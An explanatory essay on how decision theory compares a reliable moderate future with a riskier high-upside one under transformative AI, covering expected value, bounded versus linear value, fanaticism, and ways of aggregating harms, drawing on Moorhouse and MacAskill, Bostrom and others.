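# Moderate Futures or High-Stakes Gambles: How to Compare Long-Run Technological Trajectories

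## What is being compared

Long-run technological trajectories are the courses a civilisation may follow, over centuries or much longer, once it has a technology powerful enough to remake it. Some lead fairly reliably to a future with substantial benefits and substantial harms. Others carry a larger chance of a superb future but also a larger chance of human extinction or lasting misery. Philosophers and economists ask when the reliable course is preferable to the risky one, using tools taken mostly from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. The main application is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

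Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, put the choice into numbers. Their essay for the research organisation Forethought concerns how hard it would be for humanity to reach a future close to the best one open to it. Towards the end they set a safety-focused option beside an upside-focused one:

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
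| Safety-focused option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The percentages illustrate a point about method and are not forecasts. Each row is a prospect (many writers say "lottery"), which is a set of possible futures with a probability for each.

In the column headings, a near-best future, or eutopia, is one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, so a world where flourishing digital minds had replaced humanity would not count as extinction. Dystopia is a future worse than extinction.

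Common-sense utopia accounts for nearly all the weight in the safety-focused option. In this future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, about twelve times today's population, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can live on Earth or beyond it, do almost anything that does not harm others, and join a wide range of groups and cultures. Science and technology advance without endangering the world. Bargaining has replaced war, people have stopped and reversed environmental destruction, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

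This is a favorable example of a moderate future, since it contains hardly any harm. On the views that rank it low, it falls short of near-best mostly because it is small on a cosmic scale, or because its inhabitants have made some moral mistake they cannot see. A moderate future in which today's harms continued would be a weaker candidate for the safe option. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery each year, and think their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far.

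### Two senses of "mixture"

A moderate mixed future is mixed in the sense that it contains both good and harm. The present world is mixed in the same way, with both rising incomes and factory farms.

The word "mixture" also has a meaning in probability theory. *Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970) uses it for a further gamble in which chance decides whether one receives a given gamble or a sure thing. The upside-focused option is a mixture in this sense. Only one of its three possible futures will happen, and none of them has to contain significant amounts of both good and harm.

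Suppose a civilisation settles a thousand planets. In one case, a side-by-side mixture, 900 of them will certainly flourish and 100 will certainly be miserable. In the other, a probability mixture, there is a 90% chance that all thousand flourish and a 10% chance that all thousand are miserable. The expected number of miserable planets is 100 in both cases, but somebody is sure to suffer in the first, while most likely nobody will in the second.

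If each flourishing planet counts as plus one and each miserable planet as minus one, both cases have an expected total of 800, and there is no reason to prefer either. The difference between them usually matters to someone who thinks that the thousandth good planet adds less than the first, or that a large harm spoils a future regardless of what else it contains. An argument that starts from "a mixture of good and bad" without specifying which kind can therefore reach a wrong conclusion without any visible error.

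### Measuring value by gambles

Comparing the two options requires a number for the value of common-sense utopia, which Moorhouse and MacAskill derive from judgements about gambles. They give the best feasible future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. Any other future has value *p* if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best future and extinction otherwise. For example, a future is worth half as much as the best one if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction.

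The method relies on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, which Moorhouse and MacAskill apply to how good prospects are from an impartial standpoint, where the original concerned one person's preferences. The theorem has four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C.
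- Continuity: for a future ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility, at the same probability, into both sides of a comparison does not change which side is better.

A moral view that meets all four has a value scale on which the better prospect always has the higher expected value, the average of the values of its possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Some views do not meet all four, such as the view that certain futures are not comparable. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave such views aside and concede that completeness in particular is a very substantive assumption.

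Under this definition, the value a person assigns to a future already reflects their caution about gambles, not just how much happiness they think it contains. Someone who would give up common-sense utopia only for at least a 90% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, values it at 0.9. Someone who requires only a 0.1% chance values it at 0.001, even if the two agree on every fact about life in that society.

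A low number also doesn't mean that the future looks bad to the people living in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. Six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021. Whether value multiplies in this way is open to dispute, but the model shows how one failing could remove nearly all the value of an otherwise excellent society.

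### The threshold

Let *v* be the value of common-sense utopia. For simplicity, set a near-best future at 1 and dystopia at −1. The figure for dystopia is a stipulation, and in terms of gambles it means that extinction is exactly as good as a 50–50 chance of the best future or dystopia. The expected values are then:

- Upside-focused option: 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.6
- Safety-focused option: 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × *v* + 0.05 × 0 = 0.05 + 0.9*v*

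The safety-focused option is better when 0.05 + 0.9*v* exceeds 0.6, which happens when *v* is greater than about 0.61.

A more intuitive method gives the same figure. Both options contain at least a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction, and by the independence condition these shared parts cancel. That leaves 90 percentage points of common-sense utopia in the safe option, and 65 points of near-best future, 15 of extinction and 10 of dystopia in the other. The safe option is therefore better if and only if common-sense utopia is better than a gamble with a 72% chance of a near-best future, a 17% chance of extinction and an 11% chance of dystopia. That gamble is worth 0.61.

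Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative values for common-sense utopia fall far to either side of this line, so the choice is not close with either value. On a bounded view, where value approaches a ceiling, they value common-sense utopia at 0.8, and the safety-focused option scores 0.77 against 0.6 for the alternative. On a linear view, where twice the resources give twice the value, they value it at 0.0001, and the safety-focused option scores barely more than 0.05.

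The threshold depends on the stipulated values. If the near-best future is worth only 0.9, the lowest value that still counts as near-best, the threshold drops to 0.54. The value of dystopia matters more. If dystopia were no worse than extinction, *v* would have to exceed 0.72 for the safe option to be better. If dystopia is 6.5 times as bad as the best future is good, the threshold falls to zero, and the safe option is better as long as common-sense utopia is better than extinction.

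The option with the higher expected value is not necessarily the one people should choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if many wonderful-seeming futures have low values, a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction is a better thing to hope for than the certainty of such a future. But they distinguish hoping for a gamble from choosing it. A person may judge the gamble more valuable and still think it very wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people.

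### Average and spread

Expected value does not measure how far apart the possible futures lie. The usual measure is variance, the probability-weighted average of the squared difference between each outcome's value and the expected value. The upside-focused option has a variance of 0.44, more than half of which comes from the 10% chance of dystopia, because dystopia lies so far below the average. This option is called high-variance because its variance is about seventeen times that of the safety-focused option, which is about 0.026 with *v* at the threshold.

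The mean-preserving spread is a more exact notion. It moves probability from the middle of a distribution outwards in both directions without changing the average. At the threshold, the upside-focused option is a mean-preserving spread of the safety-focused one, because moving the 90 points of probability on common-sense utopia to the near-best future, extinction and dystopia, in the amounts given above, leaves the average at 0.6.

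Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that this notion is equivalent to two others. One is the addition of noise, as when someone who wins a fixed prize in a lottery exchanges it for another ticket with the same expected value. The other is that no risk averter prefers the wider distribution. A risk averter is anyone who gains less from each further unit than from the one before.

This has different implications for the two options depending on the scale's units. If the scale measures goods, such as people or wealth, anyone who sees diminishing returns in those goods has a reason to dislike the spread. If it measures value as elicited from choices between gambles, the numbers already include diminishing returns. A person who accepts the four conditions is then indifferent between the options at the threshold. Preferring the safe option there requires a further aversion to risk in value itself.

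Variance is a poorer guide than the mean-preserving spread, although it can rank any two prospects. Rothschild and Stiglitz's ordering by mean-preserving spreads is only partial. When two prospects have the same average and neither is a spread of the other, one risk-averse person will prefer the first and another the second, a disagreement that ranking by variance hides. For almost any risk-averse utility function (the quadratic ones are the exception), one prospect can have a lower variance than another with the same average and still have a lower expected utility.

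Healthcare Economist, a health economics blog, compares two lotteries. The first gives a 1/4 chance of nothing and a 3/4 chance of €2,000. The second gives a 3/4 chance of €1,000 and a 1/4 chance of €3,000. Both have an average of €1,500 and the same variance, but only the first can leave the player with nothing. The lotteries can also represent possible futures if the sums are divided by 3,000 and treated as the values of those futures. The first then becomes a 1/4 chance of extinction and a 3/4 chance of a good future, and the second becomes a 3/4 chance of a modest future and a 1/4 chance of the best one. A government that knew only the averages and variances could not tell which lottery included extinction.

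People respond to this difference when money is at stake. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, had respondents choose between lotteries with four equally likely payoffs: 30, 70, 100 and 100 in one, and 50, 50, 80 and 120 in the other. Average and variance are again equal, and the first lottery has the longer lower tail. Healthcare Economist (2025) reports that 67% of their sample were "prudent", the economists' term for an attitude that goes with disliking such tails. This is some evidence that average and variance together omit a feature of risk that people care about, though choices over small sums do not settle how a civilisation ought to choose among futures.

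### What the comparison leaves open

The arithmetic does not determine *v*, so the sections that follow begin with how value grows with scale, how harms count against goods, and what to do when moral views disagree. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach no verdict on the two options because the ranking reverses depending on how one weighs the views against each other. A separate dispute is whether the choice should rest on averages at all when one outcome is irreversible.

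The table treats the probabilities as given, but safety research, institutions and the pace of development might all change them. If the 10% chance of dystopia shifted to the near-best future, the upside-focused option would be worth 0.8, and common-sense utopia would have to be worth more than 0.83 for the safe option to be better. The safe option's 90% isn't fixed either, since a moderate future may get worse or improve before any lock-in makes its values and institutions very hard to change.

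In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) gives an example of how much such shifts can matter. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it survives, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would add as much expected value as removing the entire risk of not surviving.

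## How value grows with the size of a future

The safety-focused option is better only if common-sense utopia is worth more than about 0.61 of the best feasible future. Most of the disagreement about how much it is worth comes from the ethical question of how much value further good lives add when a great many already exist. If the billionth flourishing planet adds as much value as the first, a happy society around one star has almost none of the value that was possible, but if each additional planet adds less than the one before, that society may already have most of it.

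### Linear and bounded value

On the total view in population ethics, the value of a future is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who lives in it:

*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

This is the standard example of a linear view, since twice the resources, used equally well, support twice the wellbeing.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper on whether preventing catastrophe should be the sole long-term priority, gives the bounded counterpart:

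*V* = *f*(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *f* is a function that always rises but never passes some upper limit. The paper's example is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises almost in a straight line at first and then flattens out towards 1. Suppose value follows this curve and common-sense utopia has a value of 0.8. An equally happy society half the size then has a value of 0.5, and one twice the size has a value of 0.98. Growing beyond that, even to the most distant galaxy humanity could reach, adds at most about 0.02.

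The upside-focused option scores 0.6 on both views because it includes no chance of common-sense utopia. The safety-focused option scores 0.77 on the bounded view but about 0.05 on the linear one. Almost all of that 0.05 comes from its 5% chance of a near-best future, since its 90% chance of common-sense utopia, valued at 0.0001, adds only 0.00009. Someone who holds the linear view should therefore prefer even a 6% chance of the best feasible future, with a 94% chance of extinction, to the safety-focused option.

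Moorhouse and MacAskill use 0.0001 to stand for any very small positive number. As an estimate of common-sense utopia's proportional share, it is too high. Common-sense utopia needs no more than one star, and about 10²² stars are within reach, so its share is nearer 10⁻²². Using the smaller number doesn't change the ranking, since the safe option stays at 0.05 either way.

Value could also follow other curves, though Moorhouse and MacAskill set them aside. On a superlinear view, where value rises faster than resources, it would be worth accepting a high probability of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner. A curve that keeps flattening but has no ceiling, such as a logarithm, shares most of the problems of both bounded and linear views, but it does show how wide the gap is between 0.8 and 0.0001. Suppose every tenfold increase in population added the same amount of value,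 starting from a single person. Reaching 10¹¹ people would take eleven such increases and reaching 10³³ would take thirty-three, so the smaller society would be worth about a third as much as the larger one. That is far more than the linear figure, but still too little to justify choosing the safe option.

### The cost of staying small

Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by settling space later rather than sooner. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers had already outlined, each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second, while simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support about 10³⁸ human minds at once. Humanity would forgo that many lives for each century of delay, or about 10²⁹ every second.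 For readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person, Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate. It assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and still comes to more than ten trillion lives forgone every second.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although they seem to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas a catastrophe could waste all of it. For a utilitarian who wants to maximise total wellbeing, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out that later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from a failed or flawed expansion instead of the loss from delay.

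Safety in Bostrom's sense is the probability that humanity eventually settles space. A common-sense utopia that stays around one star forever does not provide it. Bostrom's existential risks include any that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life, and on a linear view a permanent common-sense utopia would do so. His argument is therefore a reason to avoid extinction but not to accept a moderate future. The conclusion changes if the moderate future can expand later, because by the same arithmetic even a very long pause loses little value.

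The argument applies to more than utilitarians who care only about pleasure. Bostrom notes that the same conclusion follows if relationships, character or beauty also make a life good, provided that we don't discount the future or count a person's welfare for less because many others are also happy. A bounded view violates the last condition. Bostrom adds that only some significant part of the good needs to add up without limit. For example, suppose that half the value of the best feasible future comes from a bounded component and half from a linear one. Common-sense utopia then gets 0.4 from the first half and almost nothing from the second, so the upside-focused option ranks higher.

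The answer is less clear for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today can expect to benefit from settling space, each person would lose an average of perhaps 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom compares this loss to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. But if present people have even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy cosmic resources, and further resources keep improving their lives, they have an enormous personal stake in the large future. Because they may die of old age first, they also have reason to hurry, and so to accept some risk of catastrophe that a total utilitarian would refuse.

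Bostrom's estimates cover a single supercluster. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, unless the other galaxies served some extremely good purpose.

Even strict utilitarians might find that resources have diminishing returns in practice. A footnote in MacAskill's series gives the example of a civilisation that spends its resources trying to create infinite value. It would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would raise the chance of success by less. This does little to strengthen the case for common-sense utopia, because such a civilisation would still have to devote itself to a very unusual project.

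### How much better are the best uses of resources?

On a linear view, a huge future may still not be near-best, because people could fill the galaxies with the wrong things. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses "extremity of the best" to mean that the most efficient use of resources produces far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses. For a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, the most efficient use might be whatever computer generates the most pleasure per joule. By the paper's definition, likely uses that are good but outside the top tier must produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit as the very best uses.

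If the claim is true, it also weakens the case for the gamble. Suppose the upside-focused path leads not to a near-best future but to a universe full of ordinarily happy people, worth 0.001. If dystopia stays at −1, the option's expected value is 0.7 × 0.001 − 0.1, or about −0.1, which is worse than extinction. The linear argument for the upside-focused option therefore requires people to reach the galaxies and use them in almost the best way.

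The fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter have no value does not support extremity of the best, because we can infer little from it about the arrangements people are likely to choose. Almost no arrangement of metal and rubber is a working car, yet car makers produce working cars every day because they are trying to.

A better argument starts from heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme cases are far more common than on a bell curve. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that wealth, city size and scientific citations all follow such distributions, and they think value per unit of resources likely does too. But the argument needs more than a heavy tail. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that physical limits on computation probably cap the value of any given resource, and that small changes in the tail's thickness greatly change how often extremes occur. Depending on the cap and the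 tail's thickness, the best uses of resources might be ten times or many thousands of times better than the rest.

The evidence from human experience is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both were exaggerating. In a preliminary survey they cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is consistent with a heavy tail, but a ratio of two is far below a ratio of a thousand.

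Research on perception gives some evidence on the other side. Under a Weber–Fechner law, felt intensity grows with the logarithm of physical intensity, so each doubling of a stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. Our perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows such laws, and there is some indication that pleasant feelings do as well. If so, increasing whatever causes a pleasure adds less and less pleasure. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that the law might hold within each kind of experience, even if the kinds differ enormously in value. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but either could be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

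The paper also reports straw polls in which people were generally unwilling to accept a 50–50 chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. A desire not to die could explain this result, so the paper adds two choices in which nobody dies early. In both, one option is a guaranteed ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of one's life so far. In the first choice, the alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years that are neutral overall. In the second, the alternative is three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral life for the rest of the ten years.

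Three days is slightly less than a thousandth of ten years, so both choices test the same ratio. Because the second involves no risk, dislike of gambling cannot explain a preference for the guarantee. In the paper's view, the guarantee seems better, or the matter is at least unclear, which counts against a factor of a thousand. But people may be unable to imagine the alternative. Natural selection did not shape humans for wellbeing, and it favored feeling pain more readily than joy, since an animal can die within minutes but can gain nothing comparable in that time. Other kinds of minds might have pleasures as intense as the worst human pain.

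All of this assumes hedonism. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, the answer depends on how to compare the strength of desires in very different beings. If beauty is good in itself, it is hard to see how anyone could establish that the deepest possible appreciation of it is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends agnosticism, which seems a fairer reading of this evidence than Moorhouse and MacAskill's view that a fat tail is likely. But they also argue that even someone who is unsure about the tail should expect a fat one on average, because the extreme possibilities dominate the average.

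### The case for a ceiling

Most people do not think a future's value grows in proportion to its size. *Beyond Existential Risk* appeals to the intuition that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is at least as good as a gamble with a 0.1% chance of any future, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

This intuition conflicts with the linear view, but it gives little support to the safe option. Because value is defined in terms of gambles, a person who refuses to give up common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of the best feasible future values common-sense utopia at 0.001 or more. For the safe option to be better, that value must reach 0.61. A person who prefers the safe option must therefore also refuse a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction, and the intuition becomes much weaker as the odds improve. Someone who values common-sense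 utopia at 0.3 can be horrified by the 0.1% gamble and still think the upside-focused option is better.

Puzzles about unlimited prizes also give theoretical support for ceilings on value. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite and it seems worth giving up any finite amount of value to play. If value cannot exceed 2²⁰ units, or about a million, the expected value of the game is 21.

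A related problem is fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that for any guaranteed value, and any probability above zero, some finite value is large enough that getting it with that probability is better than the guarantee. In his example, someone is choosing where to give $2,000. Giving it to a malaria charity would certainly save one life. Giving it to research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, would have a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Someone who sums wellbeing without limit and maximises expected value must prefer the research even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

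*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how reasonable steps can lead a person to such a preference. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of winning 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and he dies that night.

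On a bounded view, the man should eventually stop trading. Once a ticket is worth more than 99.9% of the ceiling, no extension of life can make up for another 0.1% reduction in the odds. Beckstead and Thomas call such a view timid, because on it a person may reject an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A view on which the man should accept every trade is reckless. They prove that every theory for ranking uncertain prospects is timid or reckless, unless it violates transitivity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. For people who maximise expected value, a view is timid if value has a ceiling and reckless if it doesn't.

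Reckless and timid views both have serious drawbacks. On a reckless view, any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any guaranteed finite one. Timid views tend to require extreme risk aversion, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that they also lead to favoring some counterintuitive long shots.

Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the lesser evil. People who reject it must turn down attractive trades like the devil's, and they must either rank similar gambles inconsistently or let minute differences in probability decide the ranking. He also gives reasons to distrust the intuition against fanaticism. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with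 no risk.

This is good evidence that people reason badly about very small probabilities, and it weakens the intuition about the 0.1% gamble. It has little bearing on the two options in the running example, where the probabilities range from 5% to 90%. A person can also reject fanaticism without becoming cautious about the upside-focused option. Some of the philosophers Wilkinson discusses propose ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. Someone who did this but otherwise valued futures linearly would give the $2,000 to the malaria charity and still rank the upside-focused option far above the safe one.

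Someone who thinks value grows linearly with the size of a future could also accept a moral rule against fanatical gambles, but MacAskill's series maintains that there is something wrong with valuing a small chance of a grand future so highly in the first place.

### What the ceiling applies to

A defender of bounded value has to decide whether the ceiling limits the value of the whole universe or only the difference that humanity makes to it. Applying it to the whole universe is more natural, since *f* applies to everyone's wellbeing, but this makes the value of new lives depend on lives that nobody can now affect. If the ancient Egyptians were numerous and happy, the universe is closer to its ceiling, and another happy generation today adds less value. Many philosophers find it absurd that a decision about the future should depend on facts about ancient Egypt. *Egyptology and Fanaticism*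 (Wilkinson 2023) defends this argument against recent objections by Russell and Goodsell.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also object that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe makes almost no practical difference. On leading theories, the universe is vastly larger than the part astronomers can observe, and it very likely contains many other civilisations. Humanity can then change the total value only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough stretch. Someone with this kind of bounded view would therefore rank humanity's options much as someone who thinks value grows linearly would.

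Suppose total wellbeing *w* has value *w*/(*w* + 1), which approaches 1 as *w* grows, and common-sense utopia contributes 4 units of wellbeing. In an otherwise empty universe, common-sense utopia has a value of 0.8. If a thousand such societies already exist elsewhere, one more closes only about a thousandth of the remaining gap to 1. Common-sense utopia is then worth about 0.001 of the most that humanity could add, so the upside-focused option wins easily. As wellbeing elsewhere grows beyond anything humanity could contribute, this fraction falls towards 10⁻²², the share common-sense utopia would have if value were linear in wellbeing.

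The objection is weaker against some curves than others. On tanh, with the earlier scale, common-sense utopia would still be worth about 0.89 of what humanity could add, because near the ceiling each further society closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. A defender of ceilings could therefore choose a curve like tanh. But then, if there were a thousand happy societies elsewhere, everything humanity could ever do would have a value of less than 10⁻⁹⁵⁰. Someone unsure how many such societies exist would have to choose as if there were hardly any, because the choice would matter much only in that case.

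The other approach caps the value of the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this approach, only what happens inside the bubble counts, however many other bubbles there are. Distant civilisations and ancient Egypt then don't affect the calculation, and common-sense utopia can still have a value of 0.8.

The main objection is that such views violate stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a probability of reaching that level, and for some level it gives a higher one. It seems irrational to prefer a dominated prospect. Suppose that the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 4 units of good, with equal probability, and that humanity can choose between two plans:

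| | Rest of universe contains 0 | Rest of universe contains 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady plan | adds 5, total 5 | adds 5, total 9 |
| Uneven plan | adds 10, total 10 | adds 1, total 5 |

The steady plan gives an even chance of a total of 5 or 9, and the uneven plan gives an even chance of 5 or 10. The uneven plan dominates, so anyone who cares about how good the universe is should prefer it. But if we apply the curve *w*/(*w* + 1) to what humanity adds, the steady plan scores 0.83 and the uneven plan about 0.70. Someone who values the future this way would choose the plan with the worse prospects for the universe because it makes humanity's contribution more even.

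The violation is a serious problem for an impartial standard of how good futures are. Someone who cares mainly about how well humanity uses its own opportunities can accept it more easily, but the comparison began with a different concern.

The height of the ceiling also needs a justification. If it is very high, value is again nearly linear over everything humanity could build, and common-sense utopia is worth little. If it is very low, the present world is already close to it, and the long-run future could be only slightly better. A ceiling can fall between these extremes. On the tanh curve used earlier, a society as happy as common-sense utopia but with today's population would be worth only about 0.09. But we would still need a reason for the curve to bend between eight billion people and a hundred billion, rather than at a million or at 10²⁰. The only reason offered is the intuition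 that common-sense utopia is already close to the best possible future, so a ceiling at that height is not independent evidence for the intuition.

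## How harms inside a mixed future are counted

Common-sense utopia contains almost no suffering, so its value can depend on scale alone. A more realistic moderate future would contain miserable people or animals alongside flourishing ones. Classical utilitarians weigh equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally and add them up without limit. For them, if 1% of lives are as bad as the rest are good, the future loses 2% of its value. If value has a ceiling, the loss also depends on whether we subtract the harms before or after applying the ceiling, and in a large civilisation the two methods give very different answers.

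### Before or after the ceiling

Let *g* be the amount of good in a future and *b* the amount of harm, in units that cancel one for one on a linear view. With *f* as the function that approaches a ceiling, the two methods are:

- Joint aggregation: *V* = *f*(*g* − *b*)
- Separate aggregation: *V* = *f*(*g*) + *f*(−*b*)

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of harm to a future with 5 units of good and no harm. If we apply the curve *w*/(*w* + 1) again to the goods in their example, and the same curve with the sign reversed to the harms, one unit of good is worth 0.5 and one unit of harm is worth −0.5.

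| | 10 goods and 1 harm | 5 goods and no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | *f*(9) = 0.90 | *f*(5) = 0.83 |
| Separate | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | *f*(5) = 0.83 |

The methods disagree about which future is better. Near the ceiling, the tenth unit of good adds less than 0.01. Under joint aggregation, the harm cancels only that unit, so it barely lowers the total, whereas separate aggregation counts the harm at full weight, as the first in the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation more natural. It is appealing because it doesn't treat misery in one place as less bad when people elsewhere are happy.

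The difference grows with size. On the earlier scale, common-sense utopia contributes 4 units. Suppose that a civilisation of that size, or some multiple of it, devotes 1% of its resources to harm and the rest to good:

| Size, in common-sense utopias | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When goods and harms are aggregated separately, total value peaks at about two and a half common-sense utopias and then falls, because the value of the goods has nearly reached its limit while the disvalue of the harms is still far from its own. Someone who counts this way has a reason to prefer a small mixed future to a vast one with the same proportions of goods and harms.

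Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the extreme case of a civilisation that fills all 10²² stars within reach and devotes one part in 10²², or one star system, to harm. If one star system of good is enough to get at least halfway to the ceiling, then one star system of harm is enough to get at least halfway to the floor, and the civilisation loses at least half of the achievable value. If common-sense utopia scores 0.8, this civilisation scores 0.2. One part in 10²² of global wealth, which is about $400 trillion by the figure in MacAskill's series, is four millionths of a cent.

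A defender of separate aggregation could raise the ceiling until only a great deal of harm would spoil a future, but common-sense utopia would then be worth almost nothing again.

Joint aggregation avoids giving small harms so much weight, but it has a strange feature of its own, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. Suppose that *N* units of good balance one unit of harm. A million galaxies of harm and *N* million galaxies of good then cancel out, so the future is worth the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star brings the net total to 4 units, and the value of the future jumps from 0 to 0.8. Adding one star system of misery instead would make the future much worse than extinction.

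An exact balance is very unlikely, so scale tipping would rarely affect a real decision. A more practical objection is that joint aggregation can give a high score to a future that contains a great deal of misery. If 60% of the stars held flourishing societies and 40% held miserable ones, 4 × 10²¹ star systems would be miserable, but the surplus of flourishing ones would still be so large that the future would score almost exactly 1.

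The choice of method also affects whether the safety-focused option clears the 0.61 threshold. Common-sense utopia can be replaced with a mixed future that has the same resources but uses some of them for harm. On the same curve, this future stays above 0.61 under joint aggregation until harm takes up about 30% of its resources. Under separate aggregation, the limit is about 5.5%.

### Flaws that multiply

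A flaw can also ruin a future without adding any suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a world of happy, free clones, which lacks diversity, and a world of happy, diverse, engineered drones, which lacks autonomy. Someone who thinks that happiness is worth little without autonomy will multiply the value of the drones' happiness by a small number, rather than subtract a penalty for the missing autonomy.

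In their multiplicative model, Moorhouse and MacAskill let each factor take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The average of the factors is then 0.5 in expectation, however many there are, but each additional factor halves the expected product. With five factors:

- the expected value is about 0.03;
- the 75th percentile is 0.034;
- the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48.

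One low score can make the whole product small, so even a future better than three quarters of the alternatives has only about 7% of the value of one at the 99.9th percentile.

The evidence for the model is mostly analogy. Individual wealth is distributed roughly as if many contributing factors were multiplied together, and people who do well on every factor are hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. Wellbeing may be similar. Someone with good health, money and friends but severe depression may have a life closer to the median than to the best.

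The model's weakest assumption is that the five factors are independent. A society wise enough to get autonomy right would probably also do better than average on diversity and the treatment of animals. If the five factors always had the same score, the expected value would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03. The model also can't represent a future worse than extinction, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative. It describes lost value, so it needs a separate account of suffering.

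Still, a value of 0.8 is fragile in the model. A single unnoticed flaw that removes a quarter of common-sense utopia's value lowers it to 0.6, just below the threshold. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such a flaw could arise if future people owned digital minds as property, banned the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or permitted some suffering out of respect for autonomy. Severe flaws are also easy to find in the present world, though moral traditions disagree about what they are. An opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, and a cosmopolitan sees millions of children dying of preventable diseases.

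The same fragility counts against the upside-focused option. If a future must do well on every factor to be near-best, a 70% chance of reaching a near-best future is hard to believe unless people know what to aim for and deliberately pursue it.

### Whether badness has a floor

So far harms have counted in the same way as goods, with a floor as far below zero as the ceiling is above it. A floor has implications that are hard to accept. Under separate aggregation, a world with 1,000 units of harm and no good scores −0.999. Adding another billion units of harm and one unit of good would raise the score to −0.5. A million-fold civilisation would score almost exactly zero whether it devoted 1% or 99% of its resources to harm, because its goods and harms would both be near their limits.

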